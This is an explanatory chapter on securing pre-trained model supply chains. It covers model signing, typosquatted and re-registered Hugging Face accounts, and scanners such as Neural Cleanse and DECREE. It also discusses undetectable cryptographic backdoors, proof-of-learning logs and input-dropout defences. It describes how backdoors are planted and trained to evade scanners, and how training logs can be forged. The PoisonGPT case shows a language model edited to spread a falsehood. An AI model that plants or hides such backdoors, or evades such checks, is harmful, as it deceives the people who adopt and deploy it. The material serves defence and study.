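A released model is usually a folder containing weights, settings, a list of class names and sometimes code for loading it all. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole folder. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing tool computes the hash $H(f_i)$ of every file, lists each hash beside the file's path $p_i$ in a manifest $M$, and signs the manifest with the private key $k$:

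$$M = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(M)$$

If anyone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they also update the manifest, the signature $s$ is no longer valid. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model.

Signing only the weights would leave the other files in a release open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that developers often leave unsigned, and reports that signing and verifying the entire release prevents it. An image classifier has a similar weakness, since swapping two lines in an unsigned list of class names would change every "stop" prediction to "speed limit" without changing the weights.

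The hard part of signing is keeping the private key from being lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, mostly removes this problem. The developer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a work account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity for a few minutes. The tool signs the manifest and deletes the key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that verification then relies on Rekor, a public transparency log. Rekor keeps a lasting record of each signature, which shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

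The log also helps developers detect stolen logins. If a thief uses one to sign a model in the developer's name, the signature appears in the public log. This does not prevent the theft, and it helps only if the developer monitors the log for signatures they didn't make.

The adopter's side of the process has four steps:

1. Compute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest, treating any missing or extra file as a failure.
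2. Check the signature on the manifest against the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that the log contains the signature.
4. Check that the certificate names the identity the adopter expects, and the login provider that vouched for it.

Software performs the checks, but the adopter has to supply the expected identity, and this is the easiest part to get wrong. Anybody can sign a file, so an impostor can put a valid signature on their own model, and only the fourth step catches this. IBM ships a signature file with its Granite models and tells adopters which IBM email address the certificate should name. An adopter should take that address from IBM's own site, because an impostor's download page would give the impostor's address.

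The OpenSSF format also works with ordinary keys, company certificates and self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so it is useful only if the adopter got it through a channel that an attacker did not control.

### How many models carry a signature

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed public models for 2025 or 2026. The best comparison across sites is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which covers Hugging Face, PyPI (Python software), Maven (Java software) and DockerHub (packaged applications). On Hugging Face, 20.2% of the signatures found were sound, compared with 50.2% on PyPI, 68.5% on Maven and 100% on DockerHub. Unsound signatures included some with expired keys and some whose public keys the researchers could not find.

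These figures measure the quality of existing signatures, not the share of models that had one. Signatures on Hugging Face also covered individual commits (changes to a model). If only some of a model's commits are signed, the adopter knows who made those changes but not who is responsible for the whole model.

Site policy made the biggest difference to how many developers signed. Maven requires signatures and had almost complete coverage, while signing fell on PyPI after the site de-emphasised it. News of major cyberattacks had no visible effect. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from only four sites, which differ in many other ways. It fits Gu and colleagues' 2017 recommendation that model repositories require signatures. Hugging Face had no policy for or against signing when Schorlemmer and colleagues studied it.

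Newer tools have made signing easier. In 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and verifying models. OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has integrated the OpenSSF signing format, and that Google's Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs models automatically as developers upload them. Automatic signing would probably increase adoption more than advice would. But if the site holds the signing key, Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, adopters cannot detect changes made while the site was handling the file.

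*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signing of whole releases as rare on open model hubs. Ordinary software is not a very encouraging precedent. Its developers have had signing tools for decades, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a large collection of public code, and warned that the signers were disproportionately security-conscious and high-profile developers.

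A developer's signature no longer protects a model once somebody converts it, because conversion produces a new file that the signature does not cover. One common conversion is quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised language models on Hugging Face. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. The converter could sign the new file, but the signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

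That zero reflects poor records more than an impossible task. For four better-documented repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the model cards had omitted and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Their study covers one file format for language models, but the same problem arises whenever anyone converts an image encoder. An adopter who needs a smaller version should verify the signed original and convert it in-house.

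### Look-alike and abandoned accounts

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security tested how easily a familiar name could mislead. In *PoisonGPT*, they edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is limited evidence that the change was hard to detect, because a false answer about the Moon landing was unlikely to affect that score. Still, an adopter can't write a test for every fact, just as the adopter of an image classifier can't test every possible trigger. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers publicly described the attack. Its rules already stopped outsiders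 from uploading to the real EleutherAI account, so the trick depended on adopters misreading the name.

A real attack in May 2026 suggests that this kind of mistake is harder to guard against than Huynh and Hardouin thought. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. The repository contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Before Hugging Face removed it, it was among the site's top trending repositories and showed over 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thought the popularity figures were almost certainly fake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Nobody reported a backdoor in the weights, but the same kind of imitation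 could deliver a backdoored teacher, and users could not detect it by checking for a thorough model card or a high download count.

Sometimes a model's name is correct but the account has a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a different model at the old address, and any program that fetched the model by name would download the replacement.

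The attack is hardest to notice when a model has moved to a new account. Suppose one company buys another, transfers the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model without interruption.

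Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded their own model, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names that could be taken over in the same way.

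After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, the company began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared, and it no longer lets Vertex AI customers deploy the ones it finds. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in September 2025 they described no comparable change at either company and said the risk remained. Google's scan doesn't protect adopters whose own programs download models directly from Hugging Face.

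### One altered model, three routes

Suppose the dashboard-camera firm wants a newer teacher, RoadBase 3.0. An attacker has a backdoored version that classifies stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs but does as well as the genuine model on clean signs. This file could reach the firm in several ways.

A model file might come from a mirror, a site that hosts copies of other people's files. If an attacker has replaced both the weights and the hash on the mirror's page, a firm that compares the two will find a match. However, the altered weights won't match the hash on the developer's own website. Checking the developer's signature will also fail, because the weights don't match the signed manifest. The attacker could sign a new manifest, but the certificate would name someone other than the developer.

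The firm might instead download the file from an impostor's account called "RoadBaze", a misspelling of the developer's name. The file would match everything on the impostor's page, including a valid signature in the impostor's name. Comparing the file with the developer's real hash would expose the fraud, but a firm that believes it is already on the developer's page may not look for the hash elsewhere. Checking the signature against a developer identity that the firm obtained beforehand works better, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the misspelling.

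In the worst case, someone has tampered with the developer's training run. The developer, unaware of this, hashes, signs and publishes the backdoored file. Every check succeeds because the file is the one the developer released.

| Check | Tampered mirror | Look-alike account | Compromised training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash beside the download | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hash from the developer's own site | Catches it | Catches it, if the firm looks there | Misses it |
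| Valid signature from anyone | Misses it if the attacker signs again | Misses it | Misses it |
| Valid signature from the expected identity | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |

Only evidence about the training run, or tests of the model's behaviour, could reveal the problem in the last column.

The intruder in the earlier example, who took over RoadBase's account on the model-sharing site for a week in March, falls between these cases. If the developer had signed its releases with a separate login, the intruder could not have produced a valid signature, and the firm could have rejected the file in March instead of learning about it in June. The firm would also have had to treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise the intruder could have deleted the signature file. An intruder who had stolen the signing login as well would have passed every check, though the log would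 have recorded a signature that the developer did not make.

### Before loading a teacher

An adopter should verify a pre-trained model before loading it, because opening some model files can run code that an attacker has put inside, before any clean-accuracy test begins. Verification is quick for most image classifiers, taking seconds for an encoder of one or two gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes ordinary methods as too slow to repeat at every stage for models that can exceed a terabyte.

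After verification, the adopter should pin the exact version by telling the program to fetch one particular commit instead of whatever the name currently leads to. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this as a defence against reused names. The stranger's repository will not contain the pinned commit, so the download should fail rather than silently fetch a replacement. Pinning an unverified file would have locked the dashboard-camera firm into the intruder's copy. A pinned model also doesn't receive corrections automatically, so the firm still has to follow the developer's security notices.

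The firm should keep a copy of the verified folder, including the signature, on storage it controls, and build every student from that copy so that a deleted account or tampered mirror cannot affect later builds. It should also search its code for model names that would load a model from anywhere else. Saraf and Balassiano found such names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, where a developer might not think to look. The firm should verify the copy again before each use, in case an intruder has reached its storage.

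An adopter who passes a student on to others should sign it afresh, because the teacher's signature does not cover it.

A failed check should stop the build even when the cause is probably innocent, as it seems to have been with Network in Network. The adopter can ask the developer for the correct hash, using contact details from a source other than the page that supplied the file.

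## A model's training history, and whether inspecting the weights can replace it

A valid signature on RoadBase 3.0 would not reveal a backdoor planted during the developer's training run. An adopter can try to rule one out by learning how the developer made the model, or by searching the finished weights for signs of tampering. Searching is much cheaper and needs nobody's cooperation, so a demand for the model's history needs some justification. The argument for it runs as follows:

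1. High clean accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors.
2. An inspection of the weights that finds nothing does not show it either.
3. So an adopter who wants assurance has to get it from how the model was made.

### Why more testing does not settle it

The backdoored Swedish student model could pass easily because a test set of ordinary images contains no triggers. An adopter might hope to find a backdoor by also testing with odd or random images.

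Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a model's weights can fail completely as a substitute for knowing its training history. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

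Their theorem shows that the trainer of any classifier can add a backdoor that efficient testing of inputs and outputs won't reveal. The tester won't find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. "Efficient" excludes only methods that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so an adopter who trusts a developer's signature has already accepted it.

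Clean accuracy is still worth measuring, because a clumsy backdoor can lower it, as the amplified one in the BadNets experiments did.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

An adopter who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the model's output, and so adjust an image step by step towards any chosen output. Trigger inversion uses this method to reconstruct the trigger of a suspected backdoor.

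Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), introduced the best-known version. They include all five authors of the 2018 evasion study. Their method treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. In an honest traffic-sign classifier, it takes a large change to turn every picture into a speed-limit sign, whereas in a backdoored one a sticker is enough. The program doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so it tries them all. For each class, it looks for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

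$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

It adjusts both until the model puts nearly all the stamped images $x'$ in that class, while keeping the total of the mask, $\|m\|_1$, as small as possible.

This gives one trigger size per class, and a class with an unusually small trigger is suspicious. To measure how unusual it is, the program takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a class from that median:

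$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Suppose seven classes need triggers of 20, 92, 96, 100, 104, 108 and 110 pixels. The median is 100 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 8. The index for the 20-pixel class is its distance from the median, 80, divided by 11.9 (the MAD times 1.4826), or about 6.7. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

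*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) overstates what the index shows when it gives a model with an index above 2 a more than 95% chance of having a backdoor. The 95% comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It describes how unusual one class is, and a clean model with 43 classes has 43 chances to contain an unusual one. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

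Clean models sometimes contain easy classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a pattern with near-perfect success for a class that nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one such pattern looked like an airplane, so it was reasonable for the model to classify the stamped images as airplanes. Neural Cleanse's search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the sort of patch trigger it was designed to find.

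### Scanning an encoder that has no classes

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to try, which an encoder lacks, but an adopter could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three classifiers, all built on an encoder whose backdoor gave any triggered image nearly the same features as a picture of the digit one. The classifier for house numbers, which had a class for that digit, scored 2.18 on Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, just over the threshold. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49, so the scan missed the backdoor in both. ABS, another scanner for classifiers, also caught it only in the house-number classifier. An adopter who scanned only the traffic-sign classifier would have thought the encoder clean, and might then have used it for house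 numbers.

Feng and colleagues' own scanner, DECREE, works on the encoder directly. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder produces similar features for different pictures when they contain the trigger. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Adding the trigger to 1,024 assorted pictures raised their average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one.

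DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask that makes stamped pictures alike, whatever they come to resemble:

$$\min \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } \cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, and $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ are any two stamped pictures. The program divides the mask's total by the largest total an input image can have, which makes scores comparable between encoders. It flags an encoder that scores below 0.1.

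In tests on 444 encoders, DECREE detected 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 without. Its overall accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.1%, depending on the attacker's target. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also worked when the researchers ran the scan with pictures from a dataset not used in training.

These rates apply to a kind of backdoor that favours detection. The standard trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, and for attacks that aimed at a target image, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoors that succeeded at least 99% of the time in a student. False alarms would also matter more outside the laboratory. If one public encoder in a thousand had a backdoor, scanning a thousand would flag about 18 clean ones along with the bad one. A flag therefore doesn't prove tampering, though an adopter who can easily choose another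 teacher can tolerate the false alarms.

The researchers also tested DECREE against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the scanner works and trains the backdoor to evade it. They increased the weight on evasion in the attacker's training in steps and averaged the results over ten encoders at each step.

| Weight on evading DECREE | DECREE score (below 0.1 is flagged) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
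| 0 | 0.056 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.6% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.9% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.0% |

Feng and colleagues regard this as evidence of robustness, because the attacker has to accept a lower success rate to escape detection. But a backdoor that scores 0.140 passes the scan and still works seven times in ten, which would be enough for an attacker who wants cars to misread stop signs.

DECREE did worse when the trigger was not a patch. It missed CTRL, whose faint trigger is spread over the whole image and which scored about 0.23. (It also missed SSLBackdoor, but that attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.) This gap looked minor in 2023, because the two image-wide triggers that Feng and colleagues had adapted from ordinary classifiers to encoders succeeded only about 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes. Attackers have since found better ones. The backdoor in *Stealthy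 Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) scored 0.220 and 0.498 on two encoders, close to the scores of clean encoders, and *DSBA* (2026) describes a backdoor that both DECREE and Neural Cleanse missed.

Some newer defences check each image as it arrives instead of judging the encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers up more and more of the image and looks for a sudden jump in its features, which happens when the trigger stops working. With its default settings, it runs the encoder about 190 times per image. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) generates a new picture from the image's features and uses a second encoder, such as DINOv2, to check that both pictures show the same thing. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's features with those of several trusted encoders. Any check against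 other encoders assumes that those are clean, so the adopter still needs a few models with a trustworthy history.

### What cryptography has proved about reading the weights

Scanners may improve, so it matters whether there is a limit to what any scanner could find. The theorem about the bank's classifier concerns testers who cannot see inside the model. Someone who inspected the altered classifier might notice the added component that checks for the key, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Even then, no efficient method could find an input that triggers the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail.

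They prove a stronger result for much simpler models. These have a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. In the main example, known as random Fourier features, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and the developer trains only the $w_i$. A dishonest developer can use exactly the prescribed algorithm and data, but draw the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. No efficient method can distinguish the result from an honest model, even with all the weights and the training data to hand. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer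 of ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, and depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of points.

The key to this backdoor is a fixed change that the attacker adds to every input, so anyone who sees one image before and after the change can copy it. The bank's backdoor does not have this weakness.

The image classifiers that adopters download are very different from these models. They have many layers, and training repeatedly changes their weights from random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a pattern hidden in the starting values could survive that much training. Their claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad. It holds for any classifier if the tester can only submit inputs, but for a tester who has the weights, they proved it only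 for two kinds of shallow network. Their theorems don't guarantee that inspecting the weights of an ordinary deep classifier will fail, but they give no reason to think it will succeed either.

How the attacker reached the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. From those examples, the model learns a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples of both can learn the same rule by repeating the training, so a secret key cannot protect such a backdoor.

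This could help investigators who have collected triggered images after an attack, but an adopter checking a new teacher has none. Kaneko also tested the theory on language models, and proves only that defenders can reconstruct the trigger rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor. Still, the proof shows that backdoors with cryptographic protection need an attacker with some other kind of access, such as control of the random numbers or the weights. That attacker is normally the developer or someone who has broken into the developer's systems.

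An adopter should run a scan anyway, since it takes seconds and catches simple backdoors. But a clean result mostly shows that nobody planted a simple one. For further assurance, the adopter has to ask how the model was made.

### What can establish a history

To let outsiders check a developer's account of the training, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a log detailed enough for them to repeat parts of the work. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, called a checkpoint, and records which training examples the model saw between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier loads checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, repeats the training procedure $R$ on the recorded examples $D_i$, and confirms that the result is close to the next checkpoint:

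$$\| R(W_{i-1}, D_i) - W_i \|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because small hardware variations mean that no two training runs end with exactly the same weights, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) explains.

Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, which for InceptionV3 was 112 processor-days. If its log had 1,000 segments, repeating 20 of them would take a little over two processor-days. But if somebody planted a backdoor during one segment, a random sample of 20 would include that segment only 2% of the time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* therefore adds checks that need less computation, so a verifier can run them on every segment, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error.

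A dishonest developer could also forge the log. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) discusses several kinds of forgery, including logs that pass the check despite containing a step that honest training could not have produced. For backdoors, the worst forgery would change the data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes forged logs that reach the same final weights through different training examples, so a verifier could not tell which examples were actually used. A developer who managed this could leave the poisoned images out of the log.

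An attacker may not need to forge a training log. Proof-of-learning was designed to show that somebody had done the computing behind a model, and *Proof-of-Learning* counts a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computing than the training did. An attacker who does all the computing to train a backdoored model can produce a genuine log of that training. The log helps only if the verifier also examines the data and the training code.

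Verifiable training would replace sampling with a mathematical proof that the developer ran a stated algorithm on stated data. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that producing such a proof takes much more work than training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the developer in their Fourier-features example uses the stated algorithm and data but plants a backdoor through the random numbers. They suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together.

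The cost of verifiable training may fall, but a more basic limitation is that it suits customers who have already chosen the algorithm and data and only want to rent computing power. An adopter who downloads a teacher also relies on the developer for those choices, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues describe as considerably harder and leave to future work.

Hardware attestation is meant to provide a similar guarantee without the heavy mathematics. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of a processor, which then signs a statement of the program and data used. The adopter has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the developer, and assume that nobody has broken the protection. The statement doesn't show that the program and data were harmless.

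The most direct approach is for somebody else to retrain the model from the published code and data, and for adopters to use the new copy. They cannot compare its hash with the original's, because of the hardware variations, but they don't need to, because the copy will lack whatever the developer secretly did to the original weights. Adopters use a teacher precisely to avoid the expense of training, though firms that depend on the same encoder might share it. Retraining also requires the training data, and OpenAI has not published the 400 million pairs of images and captions behind CLIP.

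All of these methods can succeed and still leave a backdoor in place, because an honest developer may have trained on poisoned data. Chen, Gui and colleagues cite an attack on encoders that needed to poison only about 0.001% of the training data. The same share of CLIP's data would be 4,000 pairs, too few to notice by browsing. The developer's log would be accurate, a mathematical proof of the training would be valid, and anyone who retrained the encoder on the same data would probably get the backdoor too.

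The argument for demanding a training history is right about accuracy tests and mostly right about inspection, but a history cannot certify that a model is clean. It can reduce the number of people who might have planted a backdoor. If someone has checked that the weights came from the stated data and code, an attacker must have planted any backdoor through one of those, and investigators can examine both. Without that check, the adopter also has to trust everyone who could have edited the weights. The argument also leaves out the possibility of disabling a backdoor without finding it, which is the aim of the removal methods discussed later.

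### Testing whether a model descends from a known teacher

An adopter can sometimes recover part of a model's history from the model itself. A supplier may sell a finished classifier without naming its teacher, or may name the wrong one. After a warning like the one about RoadBase, the customer needs to know which teacher the supplier actually used.

Wang and colleagues included a test for this in their 2018 evasion study. They designed it for attackers, but a customer can use it too. If a student has only a new last layer, its scores for an image $x$ are

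$$S(x) = W_N\,T_{N-1}(x) + B_N$$

where $T_{N-1}(x)$ stands for the teacher's features, and $W_N$ and $B_N$ are the weights and constants that the adopter trained. The tester takes a candidate teacher and computes a fingerprint image, for which that teacher's features are all close to zero. If the student contains this teacher, only $B_N$ remains, and its values turn out to be almost equal. The student then rates every class about equally likely. If the student has a different teacher, the image produces ordinary features and the student favours some classes over others.

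Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. It is 0 when every class gets the same score and approaches 1 when one class out of many gets everything. They tested seven students, each from a different teacher, with ten fingerprint images for each candidate teacher. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the true teacher and at least 0.443 for every other one. For the student from Google Cloud's tutorial, the coefficient was 0.061 for the true teacher, the 2015 version of InceptionV3, and more than 0.4063 for all the others. The test could also distinguish that version from the one Google released in 2016.

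Wang and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.1. This cut-off needs some care when the student model has few classes, because the highest possible coefficient depends on the number of classes. The maximum is 0.8 for the five flower classes in Google's tutorial and only 0.5 for the two classes, ants and bees, in PyTorch's.

The test fails if the adopter retrained more than the last layer. For the traffic-sign and flower students, the coefficient was always above 0.839, even with the right teacher. A low coefficient is therefore good evidence of descent, but high coefficients for every candidate may mean that the true teacher is not on the list or that the adopter retrained more than the last layer.

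Customers who have the student's weights can look for frozen layers identical to the teacher's. If the adopter retrained every layer, customers have to look for a resemblance instead, which is weaker evidence than it used to be. *The Platonic Defense* compared eight independently trained models by checking which images each one treats as similar. The models agreed substantially despite different designs and training methods, while untrained networks of the same designs showed almost no agreement. Two modern encoders may therefore resemble each other only because both learned from pictures of the same world. A test based on similar features has to find more similarity than unrelated encoders show.

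Developers can also prepare for such tests by putting a watermark in the model, a hidden mark they can check for later. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) lists several threats to watermarks, including removing the mark and evading the check. One method in its references, from 2018, watermarks a network by giving it a backdoor. A scanner could well flag such a network, and an adopter would have trouble telling the watermark from an attacker's backdoor.

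A student model that matches a reputable teacher's fingerprint may still contain a backdoor. An attacker who alters the teacher only slightly leaves most of its features unchanged, so a student built on the altered copy might match the genuine teacher's fingerprint. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this happens. After a warning about an altered copy of RoadBase 2.1, a customer whose classifier matches the genuine version should assume that it may come from either version until the supplier produces the hash of the file it downloaded.

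## Randomising the input

Neither a scan nor a training history can prove that a teacher is free of backdoors, so an adopter may also want a defence that works while the student is in use. The simplest kind randomly changes each image before the student classifies it. This leaves the student's weights unchanged, which is convenient if the model is already running in thousands of dashboard cameras.

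Wang and colleagues proposed a version called input dropout in their 2018 evasion study. The program randomly deletes a share of the image's pixels, known as the dropout ratio, and classifies what is left. It does this three times, with a new random selection each time, and takes the majority answer. If all three differ, it picks one at random. More than three repeats brought little improvement.

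Input dropout deletes pixels from the input, and only when the student model is in use. It is named after dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Ordinary dropout is normally off once training ends.

### Input dropout against evasion

An evasion attacker has to keep the change to an image faint, so the altered image often lies only just over the boundary between two classes. A random disturbance may move it back across. Wang and colleagues tested this with images they had prepared against the undefended student models.

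| Student | Pixels dropped | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces | About 40% | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Irises | None | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Irises | 2% | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |

The traffic-sign student behaved much like the face student.

Part of the benefit on faces comes from the vote. If a single pass gives some label with probability $p$, that label wins at least two of three passes with probability

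$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Voting makes an outcome more likely if it already occurs in more than half of passes. If the student classifies a clean image correctly in 90% of passes, the vote is correct 97.2% of the time. If an attacked image reaches the attacker's chosen class in 30% of passes, that class wins the vote only 21.6% of the time.

Dropout reduces the success of targeted attacks more because they succeed only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. Deleting pixels can push an image out of that class without returning it to the right one, and any wrong class counts as success for a non-targeted attack. With 40% of the pixels deleted, the student still misclassified more than nine in ten of the non-targeted images, which suggests that dropout often replaces one wrong label with another. The deletions also cause errors of their own, which count towards non-targeted success. Dropout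 therefore gives a firm real protection against someone impersonating its finance director, but very little if its camera must not misread a stop sign as anything else.

Dropout fails on iris recognition because the student is so sensitive to noise that the defence harms it about as much as it harms the attack. Deleting one pixel in fifty reduced clean accuracy by 36 points and the targeted attack's success rate by 40. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether retraining the student to tolerate noise would help. An adopter can easily check a student for this problem by first measuring its clean accuracy at a few dropout ratios.

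The face results are also close to a best case, because the attack images were not designed to overcome the defence. An adaptive attacker can prepare an image that still works after most random deletions. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the method's three main limitations, along with the loss of accuracy and the failure on sensitive tasks. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt gets a new random draw with every attempt, and a camera that classifies many frames a second allows many attempts.

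### What dropout would do to a trigger

All of the attacks above were evasion attacks on teacher models without backdoors. A planted backdoor may withstand randomisation better, because the model has learned to respond to its trigger on many different pictures. In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as more robust than evasion attacks to changes of viewpoint and lighting.

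Suppose RoadBase contains a backdoor whose trigger is a square of 16 pixels, and the camera firm randomly drops 40% of the pixels in each image. The whole trigger survives with probability $0.6^{16}$, or about 0.0003, so a backdoor that needed every pixel would almost never work. But 9.6 of the 16 pixels remain on average, and all 16 disappear only about once in 2.3 million passes. The defence's effectiveness therefore depends on how much of the trigger the backdoor needs.

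| Trigger pixels needed | Chance in one pass | Chance of winning two of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.03% | Almost none |
| At least 12 | 17% | 7% |
| At least 10 | 53% | 54% |
| At least 8 | 86% | 95% |

In the last row, the majority vote helps the attacker. The firm cannot tell which row applies, because it does not know the trigger or how the model responds to part of one.

Larger triggers are even harder for the firm to remove. A sticker that covers 400 pixels nearly always keeps between 220 and 260 of them, so every pass contains a thinned-out but recognisable sticker. Deleting square blocks instead of single pixels would work better, because a trigger that fits inside one block disappears completely 40% of the time. Some of the newer methods below use blocks for that reason.

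Dropping blocks of the image does not help much if the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. Dropping 40% of such an image removes 40% of both the trigger and the underlying picture, so the trigger remains equally prominent relative to the picture. A higher dropout ratio weakens the trigger and the picture together.

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor with a 3-by-3 trigger of black and grey pixels, then varied the brightness of the grey pixels at test time. Brightening them made no difference, but darkening them greatly reduced the attack's success. Dropout that turns deleted pixels black may therefore disrupt a small trigger like this more than the number of deleted pixels suggests. However, it would leave the trigger's black pixels unchanged, and the experiment darkened all the grey pixels, whereas dropout would delete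 only some of them.

### Moving or repairing the trigger

Li and colleagues also found that, on images 32 pixels wide, moving the trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack's success from 100% to below 50%. An adopter who does not know where the trigger is can still move it by moving the whole image. The group's method, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by four pixels, places it at a random position in a frame of the original size, and fills the gap with black.

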